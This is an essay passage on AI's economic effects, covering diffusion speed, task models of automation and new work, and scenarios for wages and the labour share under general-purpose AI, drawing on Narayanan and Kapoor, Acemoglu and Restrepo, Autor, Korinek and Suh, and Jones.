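Each stage can only go so fast, and better software does little to speed up the later ones. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, though everyone involved knows the drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the parts of a job that AI speeds up are rarely the bottlenecks, because earlier computing has already made the easy gains. In law and scientific research, they add, competitors often use their higher productivity against one another. For example, a lawsuit does not end any sooner if both sides can draft twice as many motions.

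The two authors think AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities grow quickly, so neither an impressive new model nor a disappointing one should change anyone's mind about their view. They expect large effects on work eventually, and place themselves towards the more aggressive end of economists who study the subject.

Much of their evidence concerns the difference between access and use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which people often cite as evidence that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Growth then slowed, and a year later it apparently had about 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but that included software for transcribing dictated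 notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024.

Some of these figures are stronger evidence than others. Use of the thinking models rose sharply once OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the right model for each question automatically, so a large part of the obstacle was having to pick a model from a menu, which a company can redesign much faster than a profession can change its habits. The doctors' single percentage point is better evidence, because product updates can't remove the liability and professional rules that limit doctors' use of AI. However, it describes a period before AI agents could carry out long tasks.

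By 2026 agents could do much more. In May Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92 in fees. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three co-authors in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines, that students often build simple operating systems as an exercise, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the experiment as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks without getting stuck.

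The economy showed little sign of this in the same month. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects their relaxed view of AI's dangers but agrees with them about jobs. American economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had looked easy to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan think sudden mass unemployment among office workers, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and others have forecast, is unlikely.

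Measures of AI capability and adoption can diverge widely because they count different things. Tests and demonstrations record whether software completes a task under prepared conditions, while employers need it to work in everyday conditions, with missing files and impatient customers. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan which proposes that developers measure the reliability of agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability is lagging behind. An agent that processes 95 out of 100 invoices correctly is quite accurate, but if nobody can tell which five are wrong, a clerk still has to check all 100, so the employer hasn't displaced anyone.

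### Replies to the slow-diffusion case

One weakness of the reassuring economic figures is that an adoption S-curve is nearly flat at first, however steep it later becomes. A technology that takes only ten years to climb from 10% to 90% of its eventual use is at about 1% of that use ten years before its halfway point. Low use in 2026 is therefore compatible with either slow diffusion or fast diffusion that has only just begun. The growth rate would be more informative, but it is hard to estimate from a few early observations.

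The telephone precedent may also overstate how slowly organisations will adopt AI. AT&T had to fit a machine into a business built around operators, and every subscriber needed a new telephone. An AI agent can use the same keyboard, documents and email as the person it replaces. Investors can also fund new firms that have no old workflow to change. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to, because a firm can copy AI workers for the cost of the computing, while people take years to train. AI companies have also begun to tackle the later stages directly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its systems. None of this removes licensing laws or speeds up the courts, so displacement might be fast in lightly regulated office work and slow in hospitals.

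AI can displace people faster than institutions adapt only where displacement and adaptation depend on different people. A hospital that is slow to retrain its staff is usually slow to replace them too, because the same committees and rules hold up both. But a marketing agency can replace its copywriters within a month, while the college that might retrain them needs a year to approve a course.

Some critics think AI itself will remove the obstacles. The writer Scott Alexander thinks a great deal depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important limits lie outside the technology, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement succeeds. Jack Clark,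 a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that nobody can treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. But he assumes the point in dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor say their account holds even when capabilities advance quickly.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* with the most bearing on gradual disempowerment, accepts that AI will diffuse slowly. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies, since the change "can be slow and still be categorically different". The criticism is a little unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, only recommending that we treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. But the logical point is correct. Electric light and the dial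 telephone both spread over decades, and we can't tell from their speed whether people still had work at the end.

Narayanan and Kapoor write of the world they describe, "What comes after it? We do not know." They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have foreseen computers. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that machines keep replacing people, however slowly, until institutions no longer depend on people. In the model, this is the row with 2% displacement and no re-employment, where the damage takes decades. Someone could therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the pace of diffusion and still fear gradual disempowerment.

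### When a fast transition could do lasting damage

Rapid displacement can permanently harm individuals, even though a society can still recover from it. The dial telephone pushed some older operators out of the labour force. A transition that put a third of all workers out of a job could do the same to many millions of people, affecting their health and their children.

Slow diffusion makes adaptation more likely by giving governments time to act, though they may not use it. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that laws against the catastrophic harms of advanced AI would be premature now and would aim at the wrong targets. If legislators waited for that reason and diffusion turned out faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they would be starting late. Faster displacement causes more suffering in the meantime, but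 it may also provoke a stronger response. Voters would hardly overlook an idle share that jumped from 4% to 17% within a few years, while the same rise spread over forty years might never dominate an election.

Institutions would adapt too late if people lost their means of recovery during the transition. If voters had already lost their influence over legislators by the time a third of the workforce was out of work, a temporary shock could become a permanent loss. Otherwise, faster displacement makes the transition worse but does not by itself make the loss permanent. The loss could also be permanent if displaced people never found new work, but that could happen at any speed.

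## Whether general-purpose AI ends the creation of new work for people

In the previous section's model of displacement and re-employment, everyone ended up out of work only if nobody who lost a job ever found another. Two centuries of mechanisation have not led to this, because new kinds of work kept appearing and people did it. Whether AI changes this depends on who will do the new work, and for how long.

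### Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of tasks

In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat the economy as a range of tasks divided between people and machines. They number the tasks from $N-1$, the oldest still in use, to $N$, the newest, so the range always has length one. Machines do the tasks numbered up to $I$, and people do the rest. People's advantage over machines is greatest in the newest tasks.

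In the simplest case, customers spend the same amount on every task and the money goes to whoever performs it. The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, then equals the fraction of tasks that people do:

$$\text{labour share} = N - I$$

For example, if $N$ is 10 and $I$ is 9.40, machines do the tasks from 9 to 9.40, people do those from 9.40 to 10, and the labour share is 0.60.

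Automation raises $I$, as when a switch takes over connecting telephone calls. New work, such as repairing aeroplanes, raises $N$, and an obsolete task, such as lighting gas lamps, drops out at the bottom of the range. If $I$ and $N$ both rise by 0.01 over a year, people will then be doing the tasks from 9.41 to 10.01, and their share will still be 0.60.

If machines do every new task from the day it appears, people keep only the old tasks between 9.40 and 10. Automation advances through these by 0.01 each year, so people have no tasks left after 60 years. The table shows this case and a few others, all starting from a labour share of 0.60.

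| Tasks automated each year | New tasks for people each year | Labour share after 20 years | Labour share reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | never |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.60 | never |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.50 | after 120 years |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.40 | after 60 years |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | after 20 years |

In a model with invented numbers, tripling the speed of automation doesn't change the labour share if the creation of new work for people triples too. The model covers only shares of income, so it doesn't show what happens to wages once AI can do every task.

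In the full version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, inventors respond to costs. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, which reduces the reward for automating more tasks and increases the reward for inventing tasks that people can do. An economy that has automated too much therefore tends to correct itself. This correction happens only if people have an advantage in the new tasks and machines are not so cheap that firms automate everything anyway.

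### New job titles since 1940

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, measured how much new work appeared in the United States between 1940 and 2018. They used an index of job titles that Census Bureau clerks use to classify what people write on their census forms. When clerks keep finding a title that fits no existing entry, their managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The researchers compared successive editions of the index and discarded titles that only reworded old ones. "Software applications developer", for instance, did not count as new because the index already had "software developer".

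The titles that remained include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and wind turbine technician (2010). Some have little to do with technology, such as tattooer, which entered the index in 1950, and sommelier, which entered in 2010 although people had served wine for a living for centuries. A new title often means that an old activity has become a common specialism, so the index measures specialisation as well as invention.

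About 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. These are estimates, because the published census data do not show how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if 10% of the titles in an occupation were new, 10% of its workers held them. In the 1940 census, where they could read individual answers, they found only 2.6% of workers in titles that had first appeared in that decade's index. The two figures are consistent if new occupations start small and keep growing for decades, but the 60% may also be too high. Even a much lower figure would mean that new work had employed tens of millions of people.

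Autor and his co-authors compared the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations to find out where new work comes from. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers performed, and so matched a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing to mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmentation, meaning technology that makes an occupation's output better or more varied, if it resembled what the occupation produced. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, for example, augmented the work of nail technicians. New job titles tended to appear where there was more augmentation, but automation did not predict them.

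The two kinds of technology also had opposite effects on employment. To test whether the technology caused the changes, the researchers used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier, which could not have been a response to later hiring. The table shows how much a 10% increase in exposure to each kind of technology changed an occupation's employment growth over a decade.

| Period | 10% more augmentation | 10% more automation |
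|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | +0.52% | −0.28% |
| 1980–2018 | +0.28% | −0.51% |

The balance appears to have turned against workers after 1980. However, the estimates for the earlier period are imprecise, and its automation effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Simpler correlations show the same shift more clearly but are weaker evidence of cause. Autor and colleagues consider their measures too new to conclude firmly whether automation has sped up. They are more certain that the kinds of jobs in which new work appears have changed. Much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs before 1980, and since then it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

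Such a shift would help explain why the labour share has recently been less stable than its long history suggests. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) puts the American decline since the early 2000s at about 6 percentage points, or a tenth of the share's earlier level. Over twenty years, that is a net loss of 0.003 a year in the task model. At that pace, the remaining share would last another 180 years. Most of the decline came before chatbots existed, which supports the view that AI continues an older trend. The decline also shows that new work can fall behind automation without disappearing.

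### The argument from generality

The argument that AI breaks the historical pattern runs as follows.

1. Past machines were narrow, so each new task needed a new machine, which somebody had to design and build.
2. People could learn a new task before anyone built the machine, so new work gave them an interval of advantage during which employers needed them.
3. A general-purpose AI could learn a new task as quickly as a person and do it more cheaply.
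4. Employers would then give new tasks to AI from the start, and new work would no longer make up for the work that people lose.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the difference with the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate and what the answer meant. AI systems increasingly do both. Kulveit and colleagues borrow the term "worker-replacing technological change" from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2018), who use it for machines that replace a whole worker, not just one of the worker's tasks. Korinek and Stiglitz were mainly concerned with distribution. A worker-replacing machine increases total output, so its owners could compensate the workers and still be better off, but the market does not make them do so.

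The task model can make the interval of human advantage precise. If $n$ is the size of the new tasks that appear each year and people keep each task for $T$ years before machines take it over, then in the long run

$$\text{labour share} = n \times T$$

If new tasks equal to 1% of all tasks appear each year, a labour share of 60% means that people do each new task for 60 years before it is automated. If that period shrinks to ten years, the labour share eventually falls to 10%, and new tasks would have to appear six times as fast to keep it at 60%. If the period shrinks to one year and new tasks still appear at the original rate, the share eventually falls to 1%.

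The formula shows that the argument makes a stronger assumption than necessary. People would lose most of their share of income even if AI took a few years to match them at each new task. Shortening that interval is a difference of degree until people can no longer learn a task in time to be paid for it, which would be a break. If training takes three years and machines take over after two, nobody has a reason to train. New tasks would still appear, and people might briefly be better at them, but the tasks would no longer provide careers.

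The evidence on pay supports the idea that new work depends on an interval of advantage. In a 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues studied the job descriptions that individual workers wrote in the 1940 and 1950 censuses and in surveys from 2011 to 2023. People in new work earned more than similar people in older work, and the newest job titles paid the largest premium. Autor and colleagues argue that expertise is highly paid only while it is both necessary and scarce, so the premium fades as more people acquire it. According to an MIT summary, the premium was four times larger and lasted longer for new work linked to technology than for other new work, probably because the skills were harder to acquire. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* describes a second paper that independently reached similar conclusions from different data.

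In these studies, expertise spreads among people through courses and practice, which takes years. Software that has learned a skill can run on thousands of computers the same day. The skill then stops being scarce almost immediately, and people still learning it never earn the premium. This is an inference from how the premium works, since neither paper observed a machine that could learn new occupations this way.

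### Whether there will always be something new to do

People who expect new work to continue often argue that nobody can list everything people might do. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, jesswhittles describes how job losses might lead to human disempowerment, and notes that the argument assumes AI will be able to do most cognitive tasks better than people. A commenter objected that human cognitive functions have no fixed limit, since nobody could read 10,000 years ago or write programs 500 years ago. The commenter argued that once AI can do everything we do today, people using AI will do things we cannot yet imagine.

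New tasks will probably never run out, but the task model already assumes this. $N$ can rise forever, and the labour share still reaches zero if machines do every new task. Paid work for people therefore depends on whether they can contribute something to those tasks that AI cannot contribute more cheaply by itself. A person working with AI is worth hiring only if the pair does better than the AI alone by enough to cover the person's wage.

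David Autor has a more empirical reason for optimism. He and his co-authors found that government spending on research and manufacturing during the Second World War produced much new specialised work. In MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*, he concludes that "wherever we make new investments, we end up getting new specializations". This is good evidence that large new activities need new knowledge, and AI may well start many such activities. But only people could acquire that knowledge in the 1940s, so the example supports a high value for $n$ and provides little evidence about $T$.

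AI could also increase demand for existing work, at least for a time. For instance, if AI makes legal advice cheap, more people will ask for it, and lawyers may be busier than before with the parts that software does badly. McCulloch made this argument about machinery, and it remains sound as long as software does some parts of the work badly.

### Physical work

The argument from generality is mainly about cognitive tasks, but much work is physical. If a quarter of all tasks were physical ones that robots could not do, the labour share in the simplest version of the task model would fall to 0.25 and stay there. Some of the occupations that gained new titles after 1980 involve such tasks, including practical nurses, housekeepers and food preparation workers. Autor and colleagues attribute that growth to changes in the population and its spending, because few inventions had augmented these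 jobs.

Being physical does not protect work from automation. Looms and tractors replaced manual workers long before software replaced clerks. The physical tasks that people still do are the varied ones in unpredictable places, such as mending a pipe in an old house. A robot would need general intelligence as well as dexterity to do them, and general-purpose AI might supply the intelligence. Robots would still spread more slowly than software because firms have to manufacture each one.

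Manual work would therefore probably outlast office work, perhaps by decades. Displaced office workers could move into it, though they would compete with one another for the jobs. Physical work could make $T$ much longer for one part of the economy, but it would refute the argument only if a lasting limit on robots' skill or cost kept them from replacing people.

### Accountability

Some tasks stay with people because a person has to be accountable for them. A judge signs the judgment, a director signs the accounts, and a surgeon can lose her licence. AI may learn to do everything these people do, but it cannot be imprisoned for misconduct. This is a gap in the argument, because faster learning by AI does not shorten the period in which the law keeps a task with people.

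How much work this preserves depends on what the law requires. If software replaces fifty accountants and one remains to sign its output, the law has protected one job. Requiring a person to examine each decision would preserve more work, but the people paying for the examination would have a reason to ask for a looser rule.

Laws can also deliberately reserve work for people. jesswhittles suggests asking which jobs humanity should keep in order to retain power, perhaps in politics, the economy and infrastructure. The aim would be to preserve human power rather than to protect jobholders, so a few thousand posts might matter more than millions of others. But these jobs would be secure only while legislators protected them, and someone who worries that people will lose influence over legislators cannot assume that this protection will continue.

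Work that customers want a human to do is a similar exception. Many want a human priest, drama therapist or live musician, even if a machine can learn to do the same tasks. Such work might expand a great deal in a rich society, but customers would need an income to pay for it.

### The supervision of AI

Using AI creates new tasks, such as writing instructions for it, checking its work and dealing with its mistakes. The Danish economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found that chatbots had created new tasks for about 8% of workers in the occupations they surveyed. Some of these workers did not use chatbots themselves, such as teachers who had begun checking homework for chatbot-written text.

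In the model, supervising AI is ordinary new work, so the same question applies to it as to any other task. An employer needs human checkers as long as they catch mistakes that another program would miss. More reliable software leaves fewer mistakes to find, and software that is better at checking can examine another program's output. Each system is therefore likely to need fewer supervisors as AI improves, although firms might use so many more systems that the total number of supervisors rises for a while.

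Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close human oversight can last, because AI may work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to follow. An employer could then hire many supervisors and slow the work to their pace, or leave most of it unchecked. Competition favours leaving it unchecked unless mistakes are expensive or the law requires a person to check it. Supervision is therefore a good source of work during the transition but an uncertain one afterward, unless the supervisor is also needed to answer for the results.

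Together, these exceptions make a labour share of exactly zero unlikely, but the share could still fall from 0.60 to 0.10, and the argument from generality is only slightly weaker with that figure than with zero. An institution that needs a tenth of the human work it once did may still depend on the few people who do that work, but it has much less reason to care about everyone else.

### Jobs in 2025 and 2026

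The clearest sign of displacement so far comes from American payroll records. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published the first version of a paper using data from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. *The AI Canaries in the Job Market* (2025) quotes their main finding, a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the gap had grown to 19% a year later.

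The 19% decline is measured relative to a comparison group, so it is not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. If employment grew by 10% in the comparison group and fell by 11% in the exposed occupations, the relative decline would be about 19%. Much of the decline may come from reduced hiring, and some of the people who weren't hired will have found jobs elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also say in the title of their summary of the revised paper that there has been no widespread displacement. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that employment held roughly steady or grew for older workers in two of the exposed occupations, software development and customer service.

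Critics objected to the first version immediately, according to Fortune (2026). An obvious alternative explanation is the economy, since interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, cut back. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors controlled for other economic shocks, which should remove much of this effect, but a hiring freeze that fell hardest on junior programmers would be hard to distinguish from an effect of AI. SIEPR also notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year, so any effect that began earlier had another cause. The economic explanation is less convincing for the growth of the gap between 2025 and 2026, several years after the 2022 shock.

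Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average changes in earnings or hours of more than 1%. The two results are compatible, since a loss confined to the youngest workers can leave the average across all workers almost unchanged. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before companies had agents that could carry out long tasks.

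Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which continues the payroll series, treats some groups of workers as a leading indicator for the whole economy. A fall in young workers' employment could be an early sign of wider losses if AI learns the textbook knowledge that graduates bring first and what their older colleagues learned from experience later. But young people are also the easiest workers for a cautious employer not to hire, whatever the reason for caution. What happens to older workers' employment will help to show which explanation is right.

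Autor and colleagues (2026) found that younger and better-educated workers were more likely to be in new work than others in the same occupation and industry. If firms stop hiring graduates, they lose the people who have usually developed new specialisms, and $T$ could shrink because nobody is in a position to learn the new tasks.

### What employment figures can reveal about generality

These figures don't show whether AI will become fully general, because they measure the effects of systems that still leave many tasks to people. Workers can move to those tasks, so unemployment can stay low until AI learns the last few. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the argument from generality. When the dial telephone eliminated most local operators' jobs, the next generation of women found other work, so large job losses would not be strong evidence for the argument either.

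Data on new occupations are more relevant to the argument, but they arrive late. A new title typically enters the census index around the decade in which books mention it most, and the individual survey answers in the 2026 paper stop at 2023, so these data offer very little evidence about occupations that chatbots have created. Counting new titles would also not be enough, because the count doesn't measure how long each occupation lasts. If a thousand AI-related occupations each lasted eighteen months, there would appear to be a boom in new work, even though those occupations would support hardly anyone for long.

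A better measure would be how long people keep new tasks. Researchers could record when employers first advertise for a skill, such as checking the work of AI agents, and when they stop because software has taken it over. If that interval fell from decades to a few years in unrelated trades, it would support the argument from generality, even if everyone still had a job. The argument would be seriously weakened if people still did most of the new tasks after ten or twenty years of rapid progress in AI, however many old jobs had disappeared.

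## What happens to wages and economic influence if AI can do every task

Suppose that AI becomes fully general, so that machines can do every task, new or old, that a person can. Economists call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It is tempting to conclude that people would then have no work, no income and no economic influence. But whether people have work, what the work pays and how much of the economy it gives them are separate matters. The labour share connects them. If $L$ people work for a wage $w$ in an economy with output $Y$, then

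$$\text{labour share} = \frac{wL}{Y}$$

The table shows three imaginary economies with 100 workers each, all of them employed.

| | Total wages | Total output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something like today | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Machines do nearly everything | 120 | 12,000 | 1% |
| People make nearly everything by hand | 10 | 12 | 83% |

In the second economy, workers earn twice as much as in the first, but they receive almost none of its output. In the third, workers are very poor, but the economy would stop without them.

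Economists disagree about which outcome to expect from AGI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

### Comparative advantage

The usual reason for expecting people to keep working is Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in how much of one product they give up to make another. For example, a person can gain from trading with a machine that writes both contracts and lessons better, if writing a contract means giving up a different number of lessons for the person than for the machine.

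| | Contracts per hour | Lessons per hour | Contracts given up per lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine is better at both tasks, but its owner gives up five contracts for every lesson it writes. If the owner trades the person three contracts for a lesson, the owner saves two contracts, and the person gets three for an hour in which she could have written only one. Both benefit from trading a lesson for any number of contracts between one and five.

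Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a common metaphor in which AGI is to people as people are to ants. The ants might still have something to offer, because even a superior being's time has other uses. The argument does not require AI to have goals, because people can trade with the firm that owns the machine.

In the same example, the machine's rent limits the person's wage. If the machine rents for $200 an hour, it produces a lesson for $10, so nobody will pay a person more than $10 for an hour of lesson-writing. If the rent falls to $2, that limit falls to 10 cents. The person still gains from trade, since 10 cents buys five machine-written contracts, but whether she can live on it depends on the price of food and housing. Ten cents might be plenty if machines make those cheap as well, but it might buy almost nothing if food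 requires land that companies also want for data centres.

Comparative advantage therefore guarantees only that people do at least as well by trading as they would by working on their own. A farmer who owns her field could manage without trade, but comparative advantage does not stop data centres from outbidding other people for the land they would need to support themselves. The gains from trade can also be smaller than the cost of arranging it. If an employer has to spend a dollar finding and checking a 10-cent lesson from a person, the employer will use the machine instead.

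Limited computing capacity raises the ceiling on what people can charge for their work. If chips and electricity are scarce and a drug company will pay $2,000 for an hour of machine time, a machine-written lesson costs $100, and a person can charge almost that much. High demand for AI can therefore raise human wages, as long as the supply of computing doesn't keep up. If firms build data centres until an extra hour of machine time is worth only $2, the ceiling falls back to 10 cents a lesson.

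### Workers and horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Horses stayed useful through decades of industrial progress, until tractors and lorries could do their work, and Leontief thought human labour might be replaced in the same way. Kotlikoff makes the same comparison in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* By his figures, 25 million horses were working a century ago and fewer than 7 million are left, almost none working.

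Horses had a comparative advantage too. A tractor could not plough while it was hauling a small load, so a horse that hauled the load could still have saved its owner some tractor time. But the horse's work also had to be worth at least the cost of its oats and stable, and once tractors were cheap, it no longer was.

Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, but that doesn't help if AI can already do those trades too. A reader of Kotlikoff's article objected that the engine let people do things that horses never could, and expected AI to do the same. But Leontief compares workers to the horses, not to the people who gained from the engine.

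A better objection to the comparison with horses is that people would enter an AGI economy with property and political rights, which horses never had. People could use these to secure an income without working, which makes mass starvation much less likely than the comparison suggests, although their labour would still be unnecessary. The horses that remain are mostly well fed because people like having them around, but they have no say in how people run farms. The comparison therefore illustrates relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

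### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which machines take over tasks in order of complexity, from the simplest to the hardest. They measure complexity by how much computing a machine needs to do the task. Tasks are complements, which means that more of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another. While people are scarce relative to machines, output is

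$$Y = \left[K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,\Phi^{\frac{1}{\sigma}} + L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}(1-\Phi)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $K$ is the amount of capital, $L$ the amount of labour and $\Phi$ the fraction of tasks that machines can do. The lower $\sigma$ is, the harder it is to replace one task with another. In one of their illustrations, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and $\sigma$ is 0.2. The formula then gives these values.

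| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation raises wages a lot, because machines are plentiful and the work they can't do is scarce and valuable. Once more than 82% of tasks are automated, too few such tasks remain to keep workers scarce, and the wage falls by 85% while output continues to rise. At 91%, workers are so plentiful in the remaining tasks that some return to work that machines can do, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. The wage is then back to its level before any automation, shown in the first row, and falls no further.

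The table holds capital constant. If firms build more machines, wages collapse later, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. With 100 units of capital per unit of labour, workers stay scarce until machines can do about 99% of tasks. If there is no upper limit to the complexity of human tasks, and enough of them are very hard, wages can rise forever. But Korinek and Suh also consider an upper limit, because the brain's computing power is finite. In that case, machines can eventually do even the hardest task, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. They simulate one scenario in which this happens after 20 years and another in which it happens after five.

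New occupations do not prevent the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, which divides work into very small tasks that never change. Writing prompts for AI, for example, is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging it, which people already did. Once machines can do all of these small tasks, they can also do any new job that combines them.

In Korinek and Suh's model, living standards rise even though wages collapse by 85%, because the single representative household that supplies all the labour also owns all the capital. Real households own very different amounts of capital, and those that own none would lose income if wages fell.

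### Wages tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a less alarming result for pay. He makes two assumptions. Some finite amount of computing can reproduce any kind of human work, and the supply of computing grows without limit. In the long run, a worker whose hardest task machines also perform then earns

$$\text{wage} = A \times \text{computing needed to replace her in that task}$$

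where $A$ is the output that an extra unit of computing produces. This is the ceiling from the example of the lessons, applied to the whole economy. Her skill remains valuable because it saves computing that firms can use for something else.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy, food and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. If some bottleneck work were left entirely to people, as comparative advantage might suggest, growth would eventually stall because the number of people is limited. Firms therefore use machines for all bottleneck work, alongside people or instead of them. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only at wages too low for machines to be worth using.

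If all work is bottleneck work, output ends up proportional to $Q + H$, where $Q$ is the economy's computing capacity and $H$ is the computing it would take to replace every worker. The labour share is then

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{H}{Q+H}$$

As $Q$ grows and $H$ stays the same, the share tends to zero, even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut.

The labour share of income could take decades to fall to 1%. Restrepo estimates that a brain can perform $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second, and that all of today's computers together can perform $10^{21}$. Four billion brains therefore have at least 40,000 times the capacity of all the computers. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a whole brain, computers would need between 4 million and 400 million times their present capacity to push the labour share down to 1%. By Restrepo's figures, capacity has grown a thousandfold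 since 2007, and at that pace it would take another 40 to 50 years to reach that level. The share would fall sooner if firms built data centres faster, or if replacing a worker took much less computing than a brain performs. The second seems likely for many jobs, since a basic computer can add two numbers in one operation.

Restrepo also proves that total wages in an AGI economy are at least as high as they were before it. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive economy that produces as much as it can, they must already earn at least that much. The proof assumes that computing and labour are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, its workers would have to compete with data centres for them. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited, because AGI would help to expand the supply of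 both, and because people own land and would earn more from it. But the extra income from land does not help people who own none. The guarantee also applies only to workers as a group, and individual workers can lose a great deal when machines learn the last task that made their skill scarce.

Restrepo's finding that total wages rise and Korinek and Suh's finding that wages collapse can both be right, because they measure the change from different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing at all, while Korinek and Suh's collapsed wage is no lower than the wage before any automation. Both results therefore rule out wages below what people could earn unaided, but they leave open a steep fall from today's wages, which machines have already raised.

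### Weak links

Other economists expect a few hard-to-automate tasks to slow the transition. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. He calls the tasks that remain slow "weak links". Suppose a product requires ten tasks, each done ten times a day, which yields one unit of output when $\sigma$ is 0.5. If machines make nine of the tasks infinitely fast and nobody moves to the tenth, output rises to only ten units, and all the income goes to whoever performs the tenth task.

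Weak links are therefore good for workers while they last, as in the 82% row of the earlier table. They also make current wages a poor guide to future wages, because pay can peak shortly before machines learn the last few tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much weak links would slow growth. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. In practice, infinite income means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

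Jones and Tonetti call their figures preliminary. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated, a step they describe as heroic. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even their fastest scenario, with growth of 13% a year by 2040, is too slow. It expects at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come earlier. They disagree about timing, but if AI is fully general, it will eventually be able to do every task, so weak links cannot protect labour permanently.

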